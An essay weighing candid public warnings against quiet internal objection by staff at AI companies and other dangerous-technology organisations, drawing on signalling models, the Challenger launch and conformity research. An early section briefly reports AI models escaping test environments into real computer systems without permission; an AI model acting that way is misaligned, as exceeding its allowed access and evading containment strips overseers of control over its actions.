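# Candid Public Warnings and Quiet Internal Objection in Organisations That Handle Dangerous Technology

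## What the dispute is about

Organisations that handle dangerous technology depend on their staff to notice problems that outsiders cannot see. An employee who comes to think the danger is greater than the organisation admits has to decide what to say about it, how strongly, and to whom. People who have thought about that decision give opposite advice. Some say she should state the risk as plainly as she sees it, publicly if necessary. Others say she should raise it with colleagues, in terms they can accept, to keep their trust and the influence that comes with it.

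A researcher who thinks her project has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe could tell her manager that she has some concerns about the test schedule, or she could send the whole department a memo with "one in ten" at the top. She could give a newspaper a careful remark about the need for vigilance, or give it her estimate. She could do any of these while staying in her job or after resigning.

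Real researchers have given estimates like hers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

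### Frontier AI companies and what their safety staff fear

People now argue about this most in AI. The best-known frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three employ researchers to work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Many of those researchers fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people, before anyone knows how to align it, and that people will then be unable to correct or stop it. Many also worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors and the technology advances faster than people can check it. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers so far have only methods that "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour, as Nolan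 reported.

Some of this stopped being hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models of theirs had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Those incidents were far from catastrophic, but outsiders can't easily judge how much further the next ones might go. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), the editors called the insiders' warnings vague and impossible to validate but thought it reckless to ignore people who work with unreleased models, and they seem right on both points.

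Many people who hold these fears continue to build the technology. They usually say, as Marks did, that a less responsible competitor would otherwise build it first.

### A short history of the quarrel

The AI safety community, a loose network of researchers and writers who worry about the dangers of AI, has argued over frankness since at least 2019. That year a writer on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion takes place, accused the AI field of exaggerating how soon human-level AI would arrive, partly because predicting an early arrival attracts money. By 2023 the complaint had shifted to understatement. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Gabe accused AI safety people of endorsing the companies' own safety policies more loudly than they voiced their private belief that development should stop.

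In 2025 the demand reached company staff directly. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, urged people to say what they actually believe "loudly and often" in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. That September, Ishual and Bagiński (2025), in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, asked safety researchers at AI companies to speak up for a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) if they privately preferred one. Soares and Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, then debated whether doing so would achieve anything.

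The following July, by Nolan's count, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and two colleagues who were staying said publicly that they agreed with him.

### Where one speaks, and how strongly

The researcher with the one-in-ten estimate has to decide whether to speak inside the organisation or outside it, and whether to say all that she thinks. People often treat these two questions as one. A quiet objection is dissent that stays inside the organisation, however blunt. A public warning tells people outside the organisation about a risk, whether the speaker stays in her job or leaves it. Softening means stating a concern more weakly than one holds it, to make it easier to accept. Candour means stating it as strongly as one holds it, and with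 the same uncertainty.

| | Softened | Candid |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the organisation | She asks in a planning meeting whether the team might want a little more time for testing. | She sends her colleagues a memo that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and asks them to stop. |
| Outside the organisation | She tells a reporter that the technology brings challenges and that her team takes them seriously. | She tells the reporter that she thinks the chance is one in ten, why she thinks so, and how unsure she is. |

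An internal memo can be blunt and a remark to a reporter can be mild, which is easy to forget because "quiet" suggests gentle and "public" suggests loud. A blunt memo may be much harder for managers to take than most newspaper articles, even though nobody outside the organisation learns anything from it.

Soares describes people softening their views in front of an outsider. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official answered that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that this could start within three years. This is a single anecdote that Soares tells because it supports his case, but it shows that speakers can be milder than the listener they are trying not to alarm. Coxon made a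 similar complaint about interviews. Axios quotes him as writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and closely resembles the researcher in the example, spoke candidly in public without resigning. In a reply to Coxon's post, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

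Candour in this sense depends on a warning's content rather than its tone. Soares says the same of what he calls courage, and grants that arrogance and overconfidence can annoy people and cause a backlash. A polite memo that states the researcher's estimate of the risk is candid, and an angry tone may not make up for leaving the estimate out. Candour also rules out exaggeration. If the researcher puts the risk at one in ten but tells a television audience that everyone is going to die, she has misreported her belief, as she would have by calling the project safe.

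### Exit, voice and loyalty

Most later writers on such choices borrow their vocabulary from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he asked what people do when a firm, association or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty, a member's attachment to the organisation, delays exit and so gives voice more time to work. Managers also listen more closely to members who could credibly leave, but where leaving is very easy, the people most likely to complain leave before they do so.

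All four cells of the table are voice in Hirschman's sense, which includes both petitions to management and appeals to public opinion. His scheme therefore does not distinguish the memo from the newspaper interview, and it has no special term for how strongly somebody speaks. The researcher can also choose exit. If she resigns and says nothing, the public learns almost nothing. She can instead leave a warm farewell note that mentions "differences over priorities", which is a softened public statement. Or she can resign and publish her reasons, as Coxon did, combining exit with candid voice.

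Hirschman's point that nobody can fully exit an organisation that can harm everybody fits dangerous technology especially well. Someone who dislikes a washing machine can buy another brand and be rid of the problem, but a researcher who leaves an AI company is still exposed to whatever it builds. Hirschman thought that in such cases leaving tends to mean resigning in protest and continuing to oppose the organisation from outside. He also saw that the same reasoning can keep people in place. Someone who believes the organisation would behave worse without her feels less able to leave as its behaviour gets worse.

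### Lying, softening, self-deception and disagreement

Suppose four employees of one company each tell a journalist that the risks are manageable. The first is lying, because he thinks this is false and wants the journalist to believe it. The second is softening her view. She thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in ten and chose "manageable" as the mildest word she can defend. The third is deceiving himself, because he sincerely believes the claim but only by avoiding a hard look at evidence that would upset him. The fourth has looked carefully at the same evidence and simply disagrees that the danger is large. Since all four say the same thing, the journalist cannot tell which of them is lying, softening, self-deceived or in sincere disagreement.

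Some advocates of candour call nearly all of this lying. *on lies and liars*, which one of the 2023 polemic's two writers wrote as a sequel, defines a lie as communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. The definition covers omission, misdirection and even accidents. It also covers the assurances of one of the writer's colleagues, who missed five self-imposed deadlines in a row and each time said the next one was firm, though he may well have believed it.

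The broad definition has some merit, since a listener can be misled whatever the speaker's motive. But it assumes without evidence that softened wording misleads people. Whether it does depends on how the listener interprets it, and an official who knows that company researchers choose mild words can infer that the risk is greater than they say. The broad definition also groups liars with people who deceive themselves, although pressing a liar hard enough may get the truth out of him, while a self-deceiver has no truer account to give. During the 2019 quarrel, a critic similarly objected that a writer who uses "lie" or "scam" for honest reports of biased thinking can make a grave accusation and then retreat to a trivial one. The ordinary, narrower definition, in which a liar believes that what he says is false, distinguishes lying from self-deception.

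Organisational self-deception is a shared belief that stays more optimistic than the members' evidence warrants, because the truth would be unwelcome. *on lies and liars* describes how honest people can come to help sustain such a belief. The group has met so many worried newcomers that it has polished replies ready, and the next newcomer finds them convincing.

Advocates of candour usually give too little weight to honest disagreement. Among the AI company employees who replied to Ishual and Bagiński, one at Anthropic thought a decades-long worldwide halt to AI progress would be substantially better than the present course. One at OpenAI thought the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were tiny, and was glad to be speeding the technology up. So a safety researcher who never calls for a halt may be softening their views in public, or may not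 want one.

### The two arguments

The argument for candour, with the steps that its advocates often leave implicit written out, goes like this:

- C1. Insiders know things about the danger that outsiders do not.
- C2. When insiders soften, their listeners underestimate the danger, because they cannot reliably work back from the mild statement to the real belief.
- C3. Softening spreads. People who hear only mild doubts conclude that their colleagues are content, and keep their own doubts mild.
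- C4. In time the organisation comes to believe the mild version, and so do some of the objectors.
- C5. Enough people would believe a candid warning, and act better because of it, to make a difference.
- C6. The gain is larger than what the warning costs the speaker and her colleagues.

Therefore insiders should state the risk as strongly as they believe it, and state it publicly where the organisation will not act.

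The argument for quiet objection starts from influence:

- Q1. Insiders who have their colleagues' trust can make the organisation safer.
- Q2. A public warning uses up that trust. The speaker may lose access or her job, and colleagues who share her worries may lose standing with her.
- Q3. Outsiders will often dismiss the warning as marketing or alarmism, or will hardly notice it, since eminent scientists have already said the same.
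- Q4. Outsiders who do believe it may still do nothing, or may do something harmful, such as restraining a careful company while a careless one carries on.
- Q5. If the objector leaves, somebody less worried takes her place.

Therefore insiders should object inside the organisation, in terms their colleagues can accept.

These arguments conflict less than their advocates tend to suppose. C3 and C4 are about how strongly an objection is worded, so a blunt internal memo satisfies them without a public statement. Q3 and Q4 are about speaking to outsiders and give no reason to soften the memo. Only Q2 could give one, if bluntness among colleagues also reduces trust. Someone could therefore accept most of the arguments on both lists, write a blunt memo and not go public. Nanda took a position close to this in the 2025 exchange.

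The dispute is over the public warning. If C5 is false, a researcher who speaks out gives up her influence for nothing. If Q1 is false, she had little influence to give up, and Q2 loses most of its force.

Single episodes rarely settle such points. Soares advised friends who were drafting SB 1047, a California AI bill, to be much more explicit about the risk of extinction. The bill they wrote more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed in 2024. One of the drafters concluded that the advice had been dead wrong, since the bill was already slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares concluded that the bill failed because it was too mild. He thought politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a promising industry, since people who truly expected everyone to die would hardly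 ask for an annual report. He admits that the evidence does not show which view is right. The drafter has since been surprised by how many prominent people endorsed the blunt book that Soares co-wrote, but is still not sure the bill should have been bolder, because what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

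## How a softened objection loses information

The argument for candour depends on C2, which holds only if people who hear a mild objection cannot work out the belief behind it. Whether they can depends partly on how the objection reaches them. The person who decides often hears it second- or third-hand, from people who have each reworded it.

### Blunt and mild wording

Suppose a director knows from experience that about 5 per cent of her projects have a fatal flaw. Two engineers advise her. Ana is blunt and says "this will fail" for 60 per cent of flawed projects and 5 per cent of sound ones. Ben is mild and says "some concerns remain" for 80 per cent of flawed projects and 40 per cent of sound ones.

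Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells the director what to believe when she hears either of them. For Ana's warning it gives

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{"this will fail"}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 39\%$$

and for Ben's

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{"some concerns remain"}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.40} \approx 10\%.$$

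Ben speaks up about more of the flaws than Ana does, but he also says the same thing about many sound projects. His words are only twice as likely when the flaw is real as when it isn't, compared with twelve times as likely for Ana's.

If the director delays a project only when the chance of a flaw is above 20 per cent, she will act on Ana's warnings and never on Ben's. If delays did so little harm that she acted at 8 per cent, Ben would help her catch more flaws than Ana would, though his objections would also lead her to delay 380 sound projects in every thousand. Mild objections can therefore work well where a second look takes little effort, as it does for a line of code, but halting a launch is expensive.

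Managers can also lose information when they pass an objection on. Suppose Ana's manager turns every "this will fail" into "some concerns remain". He also says "some concerns remain" about a third of the projects Ana hasn't objected to, because it is safe to say. The director's estimate is back at 10 per cent, although Ana was as blunt as ever.

| What the director hears | Times she hears it, per 50 flawed projects | Times she hears it, per 950 sound projects | Chance of a flaw when she hears it |
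|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: "this will fail" | 30 | about 48 | 39% |
| Ben: "some concerns remain" | 40 | 380 | 10% |
| Ana's manager: "some concerns remain" | about 37 | about 348 | 10% |

She can't recover Ana's view by thinking harder about the manager's phrase. She would have to ask Ana.

### When speaker and listener want different things

Ana and Ben have fixed habits, but people also choose their words to influence their listeners, and the listeners know it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through a simple version.

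Let the true danger, *t*, lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the speaker knows *t*, and the listener has to choose a level of precaution, *y*. The listener wants *y* to equal *t*, while the speaker wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is the speaker's bias and is known to both. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the gap between *y* and the level they wanted. Sending a message adds nothing to the speaker's loss, and the listener can't check whether the message is true.

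Exact reports can't survive here. If the listener believed every number, the speaker would add *b* to the truth and get his way, so the listener has no reason to believe the number. Vaguer messages can survive. The speaker says only which range the danger falls in, and the ranges have to be unequal enough that he gains nothing by naming the wrong one. When the danger sits exactly on the line between two ranges, he must not care which of them he names, and this works out to each range being 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has length *d*, together they fill the scale when

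$$Nd + 2N(N-1)b = 1.$$

Since *d* has to be greater than zero, *N* informative messages can exist only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

With a bias of 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the speaker can use at most three. These cover the ranges 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. A listener who hears the top message picks the middle of its range, about 0.73, whether the truth is 0.5 or 0.99. With a bias of 1/4, even two messages fail the test, and the listener may as well ignore the speaker. On average the speaker loses from this too, because he does better when the listener can tell situations apart.

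A positive *b* describes somebody who wants more precaution than the listener does, which is how many managers see their safety staff. For somebody who wants less precaution, the pattern reverses. A bias of 1/20 towards reassurance still leaves only three messages, but the widest range is now at the safe end, from 0 to 0.53. The listener learns very little from his "it's fine", but on the rare occasions when he raises the alarm, the listener can place the danger above 0.87. An alarmist's all-clear is more precise than her alarm. So an employee who exaggerates to make up for her colleagues' softening destroys information too.

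The speaker in this model will say whatever serves his interests. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) instead assumes that each speaker has a private standard, such as an internal score or the word he would use if nothing were at stake, and is reluctant to depart from it. Even slight reluctance can let listeners infer nearly everything the speaker knows, while with none at all, reports again convey only vague ranges. The result is encouraging, but it relies on speakers inflating their reports more and more and on listeners knowing how to interpret the inflation. The private standards also add noise, since one engineer's "serious" may be another's "some concerns".

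### Whether listeners can correct for softening

One reply to C2 is that experienced listeners correct for softening. If everyone at a company states a tenth of the risk they see, a listener can multiply by ten and recover their actual estimates.

A listener can't reliably correct for softening when people soften by different amounts. Suppose half the staff divide their risk estimates by ten and the other half say what they think. When a stranger tells the listener "1 per cent", he may believe 1 per cent or 10. If both are equally likely, her best guess is 5.5 per cent, which is wrong in either case. If she multiplies every estimate by ten to be safe, she will take a candid employee's "10 per cent" to mean that disaster is certain. When some staff soften their estimates, they therefore make their colleagues' candid ones harder to interpret.

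Morgan and Stocken (2003) proved in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* that a financial analyst can't convey everything he knows if investors are at all unsure whether his interests match theirs. Under some conditions, an analyst whose interests do match can credibly give bad news but never good news, because an analyst with shares to sell would give good news too. By the same logic, an AI company employee who calls a model dangerous should be easier to believe than one who calls it safe, unless listeners suspect that the warning is a sales pitch.

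Real listeners differ a lot in how well they correct for a speaker's bias. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) studied trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002. Analysts had incentives to rate the shares they covered favourably, and only 4.5 per cent of their recommendations were negative. Large investors, mostly institutions, allowed for this. They didn't buy more than usual when analysts said "buy", and they sold when analysts said "hold". Small investors bought on "buy" and did nothing on "hold". They also trusted analysts whose banks had helped to issue the shares as much as independent ones, and taking such advice at face value lost money.

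If this carries over to dangerous technology, softening misleads colleagues less than it misleads the public. But even colleagues may do worse than the institutions did. Fund managers see thousands of recommendations and soon find out how each share performed, while colleagues have no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to learn what "manageable" means.

### Bosses, bad news and group discussion

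A boss who wants the truth can still train her staff to tell her what she already thinks. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how ordinary performance reviews can cause this. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* summarises the argument. A boss has a rough guess at some number and wants an employee to work out a better one. If she never learns the true number, she can judge his work only by how close it comes to her guess. He then has a reason to find out her guess and shade his answer towards it. An engineer who thinks the chance of failure is 10 per cent, but knows his boss expects 1 per cent, might report 3 per cent. She will probably take that as independent support for her guess.

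The model's main condition, that nobody learns the true answer, fits rare catastrophes well because years can pass without an accident to check anyone's estimate against. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest.

*Why Yes Men* also notes a weakness in its model, in which the boss ought to hide her opinion until the employee has finished, while real bosses of yes-men usually announce theirs. The post attributes this to the bosses' own superiors, who judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. One reader doubted that yes-men are common, having worked mostly where it was more fashionable to disagree with management, and guessed that this was typical of engineering.

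People soften bad news even when they have no boss to please. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had students in a laboratory learn that another participant should phone home about either very good or very bad news. The students weren't responsible for the news and hardly knew the man. Those with good news were much more likely to give him the full message than those with bad news, who tended to tell him to ring home without saying what kind of news it was. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, after "keeping mum".

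Groups also overlook facts that only one member knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83 per cent of groups picked the candidate it favoured. When Stasser and Titus divided his good points among the members, so that each saw a weaker case for him, only about 18 per cent of groups picked him, although each group's members still had all the information between them. Members talked mostly about what they all already knew.

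Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave a similar puzzle, with four job candidates, to 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began divided did better, even when no member initially had the right answer, and better still when one did. Disagreement made them discuss the candidates for longer and share more of what each member knew. That suggests an objection can be useful even when the objector is wrong, but only if the others notice that she disagrees, which they might not if she only asks, "Have we thought about the schedule?" However, the participants were students with no careers at stake, and neither experiment varied how strongly anyone spoke.

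### The Challenger launch

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that engineers who understood the danger plainly objected to the launch the night before Challenger broke apart, but the senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the objection.

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, in which rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised that work. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, was above Marshall in the launch chain, and Jesse Moore at headquarters was above him. Because hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, put a formal constraint on launches in 1985. He then waived it six times in a row, an example of what Diane Vaughan later called the normalisation of deviance. Neither Aldrich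 nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers.

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and the engineers considered the leakage on that flight the worst they had seen. At 5.45 p.m. they raised this by telephone with managers at Marshall. Judson Lovingood heard them recommend a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard them "raising some questions and issues". Lovingood wanted to alert Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to.

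A longer call began at 8.45. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that cold rubber hardens and would be slower to seal the joint. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". Somebody pointed out that a launch at 75°F had leaked as well. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended on the company's behalf that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under it NASA might have to wait until April.

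Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again with a sketch and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. NASA normally made Thiokol prove that the motor was ready, but Lund testified that this time they had ended up trying to prove that it would fail, which they couldn't do.

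At about 11 p.m. Joseph Kilminster, one of the four managers, came back on the line and said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Half an hour later Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area, and didn't mention the O-rings. At five in the morning Marshall's director, William Lucas, asked how the matter had turned out. As he remembered it, Reinartz told him that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather and that everyone now agreed there was no problem. Challenger took off that morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

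The engineers themselves had barely softened their objection. Mulloy and Hardy heard a blunt recommendation, looked at the charts behind it and disagreed. The engineers may have made their case badly. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports the statistician Edward Tufte's argument that the decision would probably have been against launching if the engineers had shown how the O-rings performed on every flight.

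Most of the loss happened higher up. Mulloy regarded the O-rings as a problem that his level of management should handle and had resolved, so he saw no need to pass it on. The argument lasted more than two hours, but it was reported to Lucas as an agreement and wasn't reported to Aldrich or Moore at all. Lucas, who had no formal place in the launch chain, testified that he would have objected had he known that Thiokol's engineers were almost unanimous against launching. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. That view is plausible, though formed in hindsight, because even Hardy, who was appalled by Thiokol's advice, wouldn't overrule it.

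The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported a similar gap between risk estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was far closer.

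Engineers also disagreed about the chance of failure for the main engines alone. Those at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, estimated it at 1 in 10,000, those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The managers' figure was again 1 in 100,000, a tenth of even Rocketdyne's estimate, so honest disagreement among engineers can't explain it. Feynman (1986) suggested that managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or might have believed their own figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers.

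### What advisers told officials about AI

In their 2023 polemic, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Gabe accused AI safety people of causing a similar loss of information between experts and governments. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* followed later that year. It is a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and someone who had worked for Leahy's company, Conjecture, before moving to Washington to work on policy.

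The Washington participant thought that "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words, but agreed that people who hold back their beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else. The participant said that explaining how AI takeover relates to any particular policy takes a long time, so in meetings they were tempted to mention extinction briefly and move on to terrorists, foreign adversaries and bioweapons. Those worries were sincere and more closely related to the policies under discussion. They had heard second-hand that a congressional office took somebody less seriously for bringing up extinction, and other staffers had told them, without offering specific evidence, that such talk would be poorly received.

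Even when advisers mentioned catastrophe, the Washington participant thought the tone was wrong. A typical message was that AI has immense potential but also immense risks, and that governments should balance innovation and safety. Nothing in it is false, but an adviser who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and one who puts it at one in ten thousand could both say it, so an official who hears it learns almost nothing about how likely the adviser thinks extinction is.

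When MIRI explained why it is blunt, it made the broader claim that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but in public "say the watered-down version of the message". People who disagree with MIRI have less reason to confide in it, so it may overestimate how many privately agree.

Defenders of milder messages say that officials can act only on what they can take in. They have a point. If an official stops listening at the word "extinction", she learns no more about AI from a blunt warning than from silence, whereas she will at least take in a modest point about bioweapons. Habryka sympathised with people who struggle to explain their fears to someone new to the subject, but he objected to hiding those fears from someone who asks. In his example, a senator brought up "apocalyptic risks" from AI himself and asked Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND,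 how likely they were and how soon they might come. Matheny said he didn't know, which Habryka took as evasion. Matheny may have been sincere, but the senator was plainly ready to hear a number.

The events of 2023 offer a rough test of the defence. By Habryka's account, policy specialists had spent about five years urging others not to talk publicly about extinction, for fear of looking like clowns. Then people ignored the advice. An open letter called for a pause in AI development, and a separate statement ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Habryka thought these finally moved policy. He admitted that they might have worked only because ChatGPT had just shown everyone what AI could do, and that the same statements might have been ridiculed a year or two earlier. Against that, he pointed out that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had already drawn attention to the subject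 in 2015. The timing fits both explanations, so it can't show whether blunt statements would have worked in 2021.

The defence supports choosing where to begin a conversation more than it supports leaving out one's estimate. The Washington participant was inclined to think it fine not to mention extinction in a meeting where it would take too long to explain, but disliked hearing people say "some chance of catastrophe" when they thought catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Even leaving extinction out of a short meeting can cause problems later, because an official who has heard only about bioweapons may reasonably think the job is done once a bioweapons law has passed.

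## Why people who share a doubt keep it to themselves

People who hold back in front of officials often hold back in front of one another too. Colleagues may all share a doubt while each concludes from the others' silence that nobody else has it. C3, the step in the argument for candour that says softening spreads, depends on how colleagues interpret that silence.

### How silence becomes evidence

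Suppose that ten engineers all privately think a launch is too dangerous. One of them, Carla, starts out thinking that each colleague is as likely as not to agree with her. She also assumes that a worried colleague would say so at 60 per cent of meetings, while a contented one would say nothing. When a colleague sits through a meeting in silence, she should lower her estimate of the chance that he is worried to

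$$P(\text{worried} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 29\%.$$

After a second silent meeting, Carla puts the chance that any one colleague shares her doubt at 14 per cent, and after a third, at 6 per cent. She at first expected four or five of her nine colleagues to agree with her and now expects fewer than one, although all nine do. She has kept quiet too, so each of them has been drawing the same conclusion about her.

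Carla's arithmetic is correct, but she has overestimated how readily worried people speak up. If they speak up at only 5 per cent of meetings, three silent meetings should lower her estimate from 50 per cent to 46. Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland showed in 1987 how easily people make this mistake. They gave students an almost incomprehensible article and told them to come and ask if they had serious trouble with it, but nobody came. The students explained their own silence as embarrassment, but assumed that the others had understood the article better.

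Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a situation in which most members of a group privately doubt something but each thinks the others accept it. It also occurs among experienced people with a lot at stake. James Westphal and Michael Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors, board members who don't work for the company they oversee. Directors of poorly performing firms tended to underestimate how many fellow directors shared their worries about the firm's strategy. The more they underestimated this, the less likely they were to raise their worries, and the more likely the firm was to persist with its strategy.

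A softened objection may do little to correct the mistake. If one of Carla's colleagues asks whether the team has thought about the schedule, she may assume he is content with the project and only has a question about dates. In the essay that MIRI published, Soares argues that tone also matters, because people who voice a fear about AI as though it were shameful teach their listeners to treat it that way. His only evidence is his own experience of such conversations, but a listener with the same fear would have reason to keep it private.

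### The price of saying what one thinks

Carla might stay silent even if she knew her colleagues agreed with her. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for stating a view other than one's private one because of social pressure. In his account, a person deciding what to say in public weighs the effect of her words on the outcome, the approval or disapproval they will bring her, and the discomfort of hiding what she thinks.

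Kuran was mainly interested in whole societies, where one voice hardly ever changes the outcome, so people weigh only the discomfort of hiding their view against the disapproval they would face for sharing it. Suppose hiding her view causes Carla 4 points of discomfort. Speaking alone would bring her 10 points of disapproval, reduced by one point for each colleague who has already spoken. She'll keep quiet until seven others have spoken. In a team of ten, however, a single objection might stop the launch, which gives her a reason to speak that a citizen of a dictatorship lacks. Kuran's account therefore probably fits a company of several thousand better than a small team.

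Pluralistic ignorance is a mistaken belief about what other people think, and it can occur without preference falsification, which is misrepresenting one's own view. The reverse is also true. The Thiokol engineers who stayed silent at the end of the Challenger call had just heard one another argue against launching, so they can hardly have thought they were alone. An anonymous poll corrects pluralistic ignorance by showing everyone what the others think, but those engineers would have learned nothing new from one. They needed somebody to make it safe, or at least useful, to contradict their managers.

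### One missing speaker

Carla's seven is what sociologists call a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins him, the third joins them, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

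If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first man still breaks his window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter points out that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

Thresholds for speaking up could work in the same way. If a single researcher warns that her company's work is reckless and nobody joins her, outsiders may conclude that her colleagues are content, when dozens of them might be waiting for a second or third person to speak. This can happen when the colleague who would have spoken second softens his warning and says only that the risks deserve attention. Someone waiting for two people to speak out may not count him.

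Real people do not follow their thresholds exactly, which makes the result less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members sometimes act a little before reaching their threshold or fail to act after reaching it. At the lower of the two main noise levels, someone who wants two others to act first but sees only one still has about a 45 per cent chance of joining in each round. Runs that would have stalled at a gap in the thresholds often restarted, and outcomes depended more on how strongly the group favoured acting. The effect grew with group size.

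At a large company, one missing speaker might delay a run of objections without preventing it. But Macy and Evtushenko tested this only on simulated people, who all saw how many others had joined. Employees mostly see their own team and a few chat channels. Granovetter warned that who knows whom could matter more than what people want.

### What Asch's experiments say about allies

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the best-known evidence that a single ally can make a difference. Asch told male college students that he was testing their eyesight. Each student sat with a group of other young men, who were all Asch's accomplices, and everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People judging alone got it wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students in the main series agreed with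 them 36.8 per cent of the time in those rounds, though about a quarter never did.

When one accomplice gave the right answers, the students went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. Their errors still fell to 9 per cent when the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's choice. In another variation, the ally answered correctly for a while and then either went over to the majority or left the room on a pretext. Errors rose in both cases, but less when he left. This result may not apply to resignations. A colleague who quits has also left without recanting, but the students had lost an ally only for a few minutes of line-judging.

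The results have held up fairly well. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland and reported in 2023 that participants gave the majority's wrong answer 33 per cent of the time. Paying them for correct answers lowered this to 25 per cent. On political questions, where no answer was obviously wrong, they went along with the group 38 per cent of the time.
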